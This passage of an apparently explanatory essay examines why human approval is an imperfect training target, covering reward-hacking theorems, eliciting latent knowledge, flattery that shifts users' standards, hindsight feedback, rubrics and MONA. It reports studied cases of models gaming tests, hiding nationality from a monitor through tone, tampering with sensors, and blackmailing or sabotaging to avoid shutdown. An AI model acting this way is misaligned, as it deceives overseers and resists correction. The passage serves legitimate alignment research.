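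Their main theorem describes when such losses have no limit. The proxy must stay fixed, rise with every attribute it contains and ignore at least one other, and the system must optimise it completely. Moving far enough in any direction must also lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when resources are limited and returns diminish. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation will eventually take total utility below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whether the proxy omits one attribute in four or one in a hundred.

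The theorem does not cover a rater who gives every attribute some weight but gets the weights wrong. It also assumes complete optimisation. In the table, a developer who stopped halfway would get the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the proxy are safe if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at that moment and the system does not waste resources. People can then revise the proxy before the system has moved too far, much as developers collect fresh ratings between rounds of training. If the system might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

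Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe however far optimisation goes. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. This is a very strict test, as an example with three answers shows:

| What the model does | Value on the target | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the best answer | 1 | 1 |
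| Always gives the middling answer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Always gives the worst answer | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The rater ranks all three answers correctly and only slightly undervalues the middling one, but a model that switches from the middling answer to the mixture gains approval while getting worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can mix behaviours freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does or scores them all the same. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Considering only behaviours that score close to the maximum does not avoid the problem.

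Limiting the model to a finite list of behaviours helps, because there are then always some imperfect proxies that are unhackable. For example, a robot might clean or skip each of three rooms that matter equally to its owner. A reward for cleaning two of them is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

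A hackable proxy may cause no harm. With enough training, the model in the example with three answers would give the best answer every time. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that developers had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They also cite experiments in which other researchers deliberately built flawed rewards, and optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, so a developer who plans to stop in time may get little warning.

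*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the original model's behaviour counts as hackable only if optimising it produces a worse model than the original. By this standard, the approval in the example is safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that feedback can repair a reward well enough to rule out this kind of hacking. Approval can therefore be good enough to improve a model even when some ways of optimising it are unsafe.

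### How much a safe objective would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information a safe objective needs. The paper studies objectives that score outcomes, including rewards learned from human comparisons. In its example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

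The theorem sets a minimum for I, the number of bits of information that the training objective contains about the true one:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ q)

Here V is the average true reward that counts as safe, q is roughly what a very capable agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. Finally, p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any specific outcome. If p is small, most of the safe outcomes that the objective identifies will be impossible, so it has to identify about 1/p of them.

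With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Even a perfect rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so better raters would not reduce the minimum number of comparisons. That minimum is about 10,000 times the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that the minimum stays high if the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. But suppose people can teach a broad category, such as keeping the power on without tampering with the tests, and a capable agent can almost always achieve it. Then p is close to 1 and the minimum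 falls to about 2.3 bits. Language models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains information about people's values that raters don't have to supply again.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can improve on doing nothing if the optimisation pressure is low enough. The proof does not specify how low that is. The theorem also does not apply if people keep updating the objective while the system works, and whether such updates can prevent catastrophe is an open question.

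### Ratings do not separate values from mistakes

A rating depends on the rater's values and on how the rater turns them into a choice, including any mistakes. Developers see only the choice. If different combinations of values and mistakes produce the same choices, developers cannot determine from ratings alone which choices to follow and which to correct.

Suppose a user asks whether a weak business plan is sound. A rater chooses the encouraging answer over the accurate one with probability sigmoid(v + m), where v is how much more the rater values the encouraging answer and m is how far a mistake pushes the rater towards it.

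| Rater | v | m | Chooses encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants support and understands both answers | +0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| Wants accuracy but mistakes confidence for accuracy | −0.6 | +1.0 | 60% |

The encouraging answer is the right choice if the rater wants support, but not if the rater wants accuracy. Collecting more comparisons of this kind, however many, would not show which of these the rater wants.

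Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version. They call the process that turns values into behaviour a planner, and show that any values fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A person might want exactly what they do at every moment, want nothing and follow fixed rules, or hate everything they do and always choose the worst option. All three explanations fit perfectly, even for an observer who can predict everything the person will do. Whatever an assistant then does for this person, there are possible values under which its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss.

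Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this ambiguity. In any reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one that fits. Reversing both the values and the planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, informally and without proof, that a realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to describe the strength of many separate biases.

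Some researchers argue that developers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about values or rationality that do not come from observing behaviour. People already share many of these assumptions. In one experiment, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call this a mistake, although the behaviour alone does not show that it is one.

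Ordinary RLHF makes such an assumption too. The Bradley-Terry formula treats a rater's departures from their values as random, so under it both raters in the table appear to want encouragement. A developer could assume instead that people judge closer to their values after they have checked the facts. If both raters saw the business's accounts, and this removed the mistake, the one who wants accuracy would choose encouragement only 35% of the time, while the other would still choose it 60% of the time. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to collect informed ratings and to state what they assume about them. It matters much less when the target is a fact, such as whether a program passes its tests, because developers can check that without a theory of the programmer's biases.

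### Predicting the rater instead of reporting the truth

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras, so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model's internal calculations may represent the tampering, but no camera shows it. The problem is how to train the model to report it. Training on human judgement seems unable to guarantee this:

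1. Raters reward the reports that they believe to be true.
2. A model that predicts what raters believe always earns this reward, whereas a model that reports the truth loses it whenever the raters are wrong.
3. Training on their ratings therefore cannot be relied on to produce truthful reports.

Suppose raters judge a model's reports on 1,000 questions and are mistaken about 50 of them. A perfectly truthful model wins approval 950 times, while a model that perfectly predicts the raters' judgments wins it 1,000 times. With better raters who are mistaken about only five questions, the totals are 995 and 1,000. The predictor's lead shrinks from 50 to five, but training still favours it. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that when raters make mistakes, training rewards models for working out what raters want to see.

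Even if raters make no mistakes, a model that tells the truth and a model that says what the questioner believes will score the same in training. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training then gives a model no reason to prefer the truth. The difference appears later, when someone asks a question that no rater could have checked. If the cameras were tampered with, for example, the first model reports the tampering, and the second describes what a person watching the cameras would believe.

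Casper and colleagues describe a simple version that has already occurred, in which a simulated robotic hand learned from people watching a flat image of a three-dimensional scene. The hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the viewers could not tell the difference. A second camera angle would have exposed this. The camera example is harder because it assumes a system that can tamper with every sensor people add.

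The argument shows that ratings alone do not guarantee truthful reports, but it does not show that models will learn to predict raters instead. Predicting a rater's mistakes takes extra computation, so reporting what the model has already calculated might be easier to learn. But language models are first trained to predict what people write, including their mistakes. *ARC's first technical report*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2021, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The centre looks for methods that would work even in the worst case, so the mere possibility that a model will learn to predict raters is a problem for it.

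Developers can test whether a model repeats its raters' mistakes by asking it questions that most raters get wrong but to which the developers know the answer. A model that passes might still behave differently on questions to which nobody knows the answer.

### Approval is not the good, and it can change

Even a well-informed, completely honest rater may approve of something bad. Casper and colleagues observe that reward models learn "human approval instead of human benefit", so training can favour undesirable actions that people approve of. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that preferences are the wrong target. They propose that an assistant instead follow standards suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects, much as a good teacher follows standards that students' ratings may not reflect.

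A company can partly meet this objection by asking raters whether an answer meets the standard, regardless of whether they like it. The quality of the ratings then depends on the question. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise an instruction from *Constitutional AI* to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. Politeness and friendliness are not the same as harmlessness, and the four qualities can conflict, so even a perfectly careful judge would be applying the wrong test.

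A harder problem is that an AI system can change what people approve of. Suppose a user rates candid advice 7 out of 10 and flattery 5, and that receiving candid advice would leave the user's standards unchanged. After one week of flattery, however, the user comes to expect it and rates flattery 9 and candid advice 4.

| Advice over three weeks | Ratings at the time | By the original standards | By the later standards |
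|---|---|---|---|
| Always candid | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | 21 | 12 |
| Always flattering | 5 + 9 + 9 = 23 | 15 | 27 |

Suppose that a user who is flattered for three weeks comes to prefer flattery. A system trained to maximise ratings over that period will flatter this user, and part of its reward will come from having changed the user's mind. The user may sincerely prefer the result even though it is worse by their original standards, and the ratings cannot show which standards should count. Some changes in standards are good. A student who learns to appreciate detailed criticism, for example, may come to dislike the praise they used to want.

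The system's incentive to change the user depends heavily on the period over which it earns reward. If each answer earns only its own immediate rating, candour earns more, 7 to 5, and the system gains nothing by changing the user. InstructGPT's training was close to this, since hired raters compared single answers to prompts. The risk is greater when a company optimises for long-term satisfaction or for how often people come back. In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed systems that can influence preferences and found that shortening that period helps only partly. They also compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and each either permitted some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

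One could forbid manipulation directly. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining it as pushing people into situations where they act very badly, judged by their own values. A system can apply this definition only if it already has a good account of those values, and by the argument about values and mistakes, behaviour alone does not provide one.

### The case for considered approval

The most ambitious defence of approval predates RLHF for language models. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later led the research that popularised RLHF, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimated rating. The overseer can have help from other AI systems, including earlier versions of the agent. Approval here means the considered judgement of a person with such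 help, rather than a click on a thumbs-up button.

This answers a good part of each argument. The overseer judges actions before they happen. An agent managing the electricity grid would have to propose loosening the safety thresholds, and an overseer who understood the proposal would reject it, even though looser thresholds would reduce outages. The overseer could also reject plans to tamper with cameras or to make users dependent on flattery. Treating considered judgement as the best available guide to someone's values is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. An overseer who makes a mistake can notice it later and stop approving, and an agent that follows approval has no separate goal to defend.

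Safety of this kind limits what an AI can achieve. Marklund and colleagues point out that the great promise of very capable systems is doing things people do not know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that this relies on rewarding outcomes. An overseer who approves only plans they understand would reject some of the best ones. They could instead approve plans that an AI adviser recommends, but then they would have to trust the adviser. Casper and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, because someone first has to make sure that the AI giving the feedback is aligned.

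Nobody can think at length about every action, so the agent must also learn to estimate most of these judgements from a limited number of real ones. Errors can then return in cases the overseer never examined, and strong optimisation can find them.

Defenders can reply that the real judgements could be much better than they have usually been. Much early RLHF relied on contractors who spent a few minutes or less on each comparison. OpenAI gave contractors more time and support for WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions by searching the web. They worked from a 17-page manual, passed a trial that the researchers checked by hand, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison, with citations available. Even ten minutes is far less than prolonged thought. Spending an hour on each of the roughly 33,000 prompts that OpenAI's raters ranked for InstructGPT would occupy about 18 people for a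 year, which a large AI company could easily afford.

Failures with hurried raters are weak evidence that approval itself cannot work, since raters with more time might do better. But Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked model-written summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

### Which problems are fundamental

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF and class 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental. They write in their closing discussion that RLHF cannot fully solve the fundamental ones, and earlier they recommend avoiding these or compensating for them by other means. The passage with that recommendation also states that RLHF "could" fully address them, which must be a misprint for "could not".

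The ten problems labeled "fundamental" are of several kinds. Only two, very hard tasks and misleading answers, concern limits on how well people can judge. Two more are trade-offs in collecting data. Better ratings cost more, and richer kinds of feedback take more effort to give. The paper calls these trade-offs unavoidable in practice, but a larger budget would ease both.

The other six problems would remain even if every rating were correct. Two concern whether a reward function can represent one person's changing values or the values of a whole society. The paper's appendix describes the societal problem as a limitation of AI alignment in general, so it would also apply to most alternatives to RLHF. The remaining four are that reward models generalise badly from correct ratings, that optimisation exploits imperfect rewards, that models can fail in new situations even after faultless training,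 and that capable agents tend to seek power. According to the appendix, three of the six are borderline, and better sampling or better models of human choice should reduce them.

The tractable list includes the problem of raters who see only part of what happened, on the grounds that developers can show them everything the model observes, although presenting it clearly may be difficult. This reasoning works well for an incomplete installation log but is less convincing for the tampered cameras, where the raters and the model receive the same images and the missing information exists only in the model's internal calculations.

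### What would survive an ideal rater

An ideal rater could be one who makes no mistakes on the answers they actually rate, or one who would make none on any answer a model could give. Careful experts might come close to the first standard in some subjects. Both sides accept the second as sufficient, and it also requires a reward model that copies the rater without error.

| Argument | Faultless on the answers they rate | Faultless on every possible answer, and copied perfectly |
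|---|---|---|
| Optimisation finds the remaining errors | Survives, because the reward model must guess about all other answers | Fails |
| Ratings do not separate values from mistakes | Fails if developers know that the rater makes no mistakes | Fails on the same condition |
| Predicting the rater earns as much as telling the truth | Survives, because both kinds of model fit the ratings | Fails, because the rater always believes the truth |
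| Approval is not the good, and it can change | Survives if the system can influence the standards that raters apply | Fails only once someone has decided which standards are the target |

One argument is that ratings alone cannot separate a rater's values from their mistakes, because a consistent bias and a sincere preference can produce identical choices. Developers would therefore need other evidence that a rater is faultless. They can check the rater against known answers on factual questions, but on questions of value they have to rely on an assumption, such as that people judge better when they are informed and have time to think.

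The arguments about optimisation and truthful reports hold unless a rater could correctly judge answers that nobody has yet seen, including answers to questions that no person can check. Assistance can help people judge a wider range of answers well, but strong training may still lead a model to produce answers outside that range. The risk therefore depends on how strongly developers optimise for approval as well as on which raters they hire.

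If three weeks of flattery change a user's standards, a rater could judge the flattery by the standards the user had before or after. More skill or information cannot settle which to use, so someone has to choose. A system that keeps influencing users while it learns from their ratings will affect that choice too.

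## Changing what is optimised

Critiques and debate help raters see more, and a penalty on agreement corrects the reward learned from their choices. With either approach, training still optimises immediate approval. Developers can also change when people judge an answer, what they judge, or whether a person judges it at all.

| Proposal | What earns reward | Where human judgement comes back |
|---|---|---|
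| Hindsight feedback | A good rating from someone who has seen what followed from the answer | The rater judges the outcome, and designers choose which outcomes to show |
| Automatic checks and expert scoring rules | Passing a test or meeting listed criteria | People write the tests and criteria |
| Approval of each step | An overseer's forecast that the step will help | The overseer has to understand the step |
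| Written principles | Agreement with a document, often as judged by another model | People write the document and test the trained model |

### Rating advice after its consequences

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat doesn't yet know whether the television it recommended is suitable. They have to predict this, and the assistant's own words influence the prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that immediate ratings therefore reward assistants for making people too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, postpones the rating:

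1. A customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution, and may also want a low price. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.
2. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A simulator works out what happens next, for example whether the product has the required feature.
4. A rater who knows the conversation and the outcome compares two such shops and picks the better one.
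5. The developers train the assistant on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

In training, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) played the customer, the simulator and the rater, so bad advice didn't affect any real customers. The researchers tested advice on shopping, restaurants and courses, and collected 10,000 training comparisons for each.

The target was measured separately from the ratings. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. Anyone else scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. In one conversation, the two televisions listed with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended a third television for $1,010 and told the customer it had 8K resolution, although the product data did not specify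 this. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning and also by a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Ratings and true value both run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | True value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
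| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct learning from comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct learning from comparisons | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the assistant earned almost perfect ratings, but its customers would have done better on average by leaving the shop.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people on Prolific shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the assistant before and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

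| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings hardly differed, so a company that asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. Participants needed no special skill to tell the two apart once they knew one more fact. But the experiment was simple, because the researchers gave participants their requirements and ready-made questions to ask, and a single fact largely decided whether a purchase was good.

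### When the simulation leaves something out

Simulating outcomes in the shop was fairly easy because the product data largely determined what would happen. The simulator also did not need to be very capable: when the researchers used the small assistant model as its own simulator, the true value under reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that a simulator's errors do limited harm because it is not shown what the assistant told the customer, so persuasive advice cannot make the simulated outcome look better.

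This protects against persuasion, but the assistant still influences what the customer does. If a simulator wrongly predicted that extended warranties always pay off, training would teach the assistant to sell them, because both the customer and the rater would be satisfied with the simulated result.

Using a model as the rater adds another possible source of error. The researchers compared the model's choices with people's in 10 shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, and the model agreed with the majority every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in 18.

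Some consequences also arrive too late for a short simulation. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and a rater sees N steps. The rater's comparison of two answers can then be wrong, because of what lies beyond those steps, by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results of a single step. As a share of everything at stake, this is γ^(N+1). If γ is 0.9, a simulation of ten steps leaves out 31%. If γ is 0.99, because the distant future matters more, ten steps leave out 90%, and it takes about 300 to bring this below 5%. Liang and colleagues use this bound to prove that a long enough view makes ratings as good as those of someone who saw everything that followed. The proof says nothing about whether a simulator can predict 300 steps correctly.

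The difference matters for personal advice. A shopper soon finds out that a television lacks a feature. But Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment tentatively suggests that flattery slowly makes people less satisfied with their friends, and a simulator can show a rater this effect only if its model of people includes it. False beliefs may never produce a visible failure.

A simulation can also leave out facts about the present, such as the alternatives a customer had. In another test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two products had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight claimed that the $950 one was the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because hindsight covered only that product. When the researchers showed raters complete information about the outcome, ratings and true value rose together during training.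 For advice about a quarrel between friends, complete information would have to include how the advice affected the other friend, and designers would have to decide how much that counts.

### Outcomes that a program can check

Some results can be checked without simulation. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules. Flattery and confident language don't affect either check. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, the programs became more correct when the reward required them to pass every unit test.

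People still decide what to check, and they can get it wrong. Tests cover only some inputs, so a model can earn full reward by writing a program that recognises those inputs and returns stored answers. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a possible failure in one of its own experiments. A proof checker confirms a theorem as written in the checker's language, which may not be the theorem the writer meant. For example, Lean will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, because its subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero. Someone who meant ordinary subtraction would have a valid proof of the wrong statement. More careful mathematicians can prevent this mistake, so human skill matters even where no human rates the answer.

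For answers that a program cannot check directly, experts can write a rubric, a list of specific criteria with points for each. HealthBench does this for medicine. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. HealthBench was designed to evaluate models, but rubric scores can also be used as a reward in training.

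With a rubric, experts decide in advance what a good answer to a particular patient must contain, and a grader then checks for those items. Checking for listed items is easier to do consistently than giving an overall score for empathy or safety. The clinicians who used Spring Health's detailed form agreed with each other much more closely than the psychiatrists who scored broad qualities, although the two groups also differed in training and background. But physicians can disagree about what belongs in a rubric, and once one of them has chosen the criteria, nobody can see that disagreement from the scores alone.

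The point values can also be wrong. Suppose a patient describes signs of a heart attack, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising an emergency call and 4 points each for five other useful things. An answer that does all five other things but doesn't advise the call scores 20. One that advises the call and does only one other thing scores 14. Training on this rubric would favour the more dangerous answer, even if the grader applied every criterion perfectly. The physicians could fix this case by making the emergency advice a condition for earning any points.

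Averages across many conversations hide dangerous failures in a similar way. According to the same 2025 survey, the leading models' average HealthBench score doubled within a year, but performance dropped by a third in the worst case. Models also remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. An assistant that gives the right emergency advice 90% of the time looks good on average but has a 65% chance of failing at least one of ten patients. Developers get little warning of such failures from a reward that averages over answers.

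Much of what people mean by "helpful" and "harmless" has no comparable check:

| What someone wants | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A working program | Unit tests | Inputs that no test covers |
| A correct proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Safe medical advice | Criteria written by physicians | Anything the physicians left out or gave too few points |
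| Comfort after a loss | None beyond people's judgement | |
| Fair advice about a quarrel | None, since the other person's account is missing | |
| A refusal that prevents harm | A list of forbidden content | Harm from an answer that looks innocent, or from refusing someone with a good reason |

A company could also write a rubric for comfort or fairness, but the criteria would be opinions about comfort and fairness. Checks also cannot establish how much correctness should matter relative to kindness. A company that adds a checked reward to one based on users' ratings has to choose the weights, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update.

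### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

An AI system that works in several steps can influence how its later work is checked. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind demonstrated this with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the first step required the tests to be valid and correct, but not to cover the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output. Its programs passed these tests and earned high rewards, but did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld.

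The model learned this because ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for later rewards. In a situation s, it favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + γ · (reward at the next step) + γ² · (reward at the step after that) + …

An easy test earns nothing extra when the model writes it, but it makes the next reward easier to get. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes this credit. It favours the action with the highest value of

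r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, based on a forecast of how useful the action will be. "Myopic" means that training looks no further than the current step. Any planning ahead has to come from the overseer, much as in Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents.

In a grid world, for instance, an agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in. The designers want one block in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two. If pushing in one block takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in two takes 30, the agent earns 0.90 for the first and 1.70 for the second, so ordinary training teaches it to block the camera. With MONA, the agent loses 0.01 for moving a block in front of the camera and earns approval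 only if the overseer thinks the move is useful.

In the third experiment, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

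Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the monitor detected almost none of this. For a Welsh woman who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, whom the data marked for acceptance, the model wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English woman, marked for rejection, it wrote that she had very little disposable income.

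To confirm that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed it while keeping the rest of the application and the rewarded decision the same. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as before, which was close to the best possible without using nationality.

Both methods used the same rewards in the two language-model experiments, so the difference came from how training assigned credit. The overseer did not have to notice the tests' poor coverage or decode the summaries. MONA therefore differs from assistance for raters, which helps only if raters then detect the problem.

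However, the experiments were designed to produce such behaviour. The programming model was first instructed to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, and the two tasks with language models had only two steps. The experiments show how the method works, but not how often real systems would learn similar tricks. The monitor also mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the ordinary model still hid nationality, probably because it was reluctant to mention it from the start.

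### When outcomes help and when they mislead

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback, citing the method of Liang and colleagues as an example. They tested a similar idea in the loan task by replacing the overseer's forecast with the result when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The hidden signals came back because a summary with the right tone led the copy to the rewarded decision. Optimising one step at a time did not prevent this once approval depended on what happened afterwards.

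The MONA paper recommends that overseers approve an action only if they can see why it would help. In the safest version, the overseer asks whether the action would help them complete the task themselves. In a less restrictive one, the overseer asks whether it would help the AI, without looking at what the AI does next. An overseer could also consult a prediction market or a research team, but better forecasters create a new risk. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the action, and the overseer would then approve it without knowing why the reward would be high. If the overseer waits for the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

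The two sets of results are compatible because the outcomes differed in how well they matched what people wanted. In the shop, the outcome was close to what the customer wanted, and the main problem was the forecast. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded discrimination but the overseer's own forecast did not, so looking further ahead gave the overseer more information about the wrong thing. Hindsight is therefore more useful when people can recognise a good result but cannot predict it, and foresight is safer when the measured result leaves out something people would object to.

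Real advice can have both faults. Someone who follows advice to send a friend a harsh message and gets an apology may rate the advice highly in hindsight, even though the friend apologised only to end the argument. An overseer reading the advice beforehand might have thought it unfair, but could not have known how the friend would respond.

MONA removes the reward for setting up a future gain, such as flattering users now so that they give higher ratings in later weeks, but a flattering answer can still earn a high rating at once. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA cannot solve this kind of sycophancy. A model trained with MONA even has an incentive to persuade its overseer that the current step is good, so the quality of the rater still matters at every step.

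### What step-by-step approval costs

Like an approval-directed agent, a system trained with MONA can miss good ideas that its overseer does not understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that at first looked like a blunder to top players, who later judged it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained with MONA would find such moves, since no overseer would have predicted their value.

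The MONA paper accepts that its method will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Whether this is a loss depends on how well the measure captures the goal. In the programming experiment, the MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, lower reward would mean worse play. The same probably applies to proving a formal statement that people have checked carefully, since a strange step does no harm if the proof is valid. The case for MONA is stronger for tasks with vague goals, such as managing a business, where an unfamiliar strategy may earn high reward by exploiting what the measure omits.

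Poor forecasts also reduce performance. In the grid world, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval. With larger errors, the agent had to look more steps ahead to finish the task, but looking further ahead also made it more likely to block the camera. Designers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole task, and must also decide how much each step contains. Large steps leave room for harm within a step, while very small ones require the overseer to judge much more often.

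In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the possible harm was limited and better monitoring seemed sufficient. That judgement is harder to defend now. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey also notes that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. These developments strengthen the case for testing MONA on current systems but are not evidence that it would have prevented the incidents.

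### Training on written principles

Written principles can apply to a single flattering answer, which MONA does not address. *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced this approach to make models harmless. A model criticised its own answers against a written principle, rewrote them, and was trained on the rewrites. A model applying the principles then replaced the human raters.

This made the standard easier to inspect, because people can read a principle and disagree with it, but they can't reconstruct what each of Anthropic's earlier workers meant by "harmful". People still have to choose the principles, though, and a model has to interpret them. If that model rates flattery as friendly, instructing it to prefer friendly answers will reward flattery.

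Companies now also write much longer documents about how their assistants should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. An assistant may still not behave as its document describes. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, made its assistant flatter users.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested ways of getting a model to follow such a document. The work started from a serious failure in earlier Claude models, which in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no tasks where the model used tools.

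They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

| Additional training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, in larger quantity | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
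| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

Training on examples of correct behaviour had little effect until the examples also included good reasons for it. Data in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked about as well as 28 times as much data in which the AI itself faced temptations. The advice data also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on the temptations reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in the audit, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

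When the researchers used the preference model from RLHF to select the examples, the result was worse than the 15% achieved by asking a model specifically whether the AI had resisted the temptation. They suspect that the preference model was poor at judging good behaviour in such situations. The most important step in producing the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%. The improvement therefore depended on how a model interpreted a text written by people, and no person rated each answer.

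The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit persisted through subsequent reinforcement learning.

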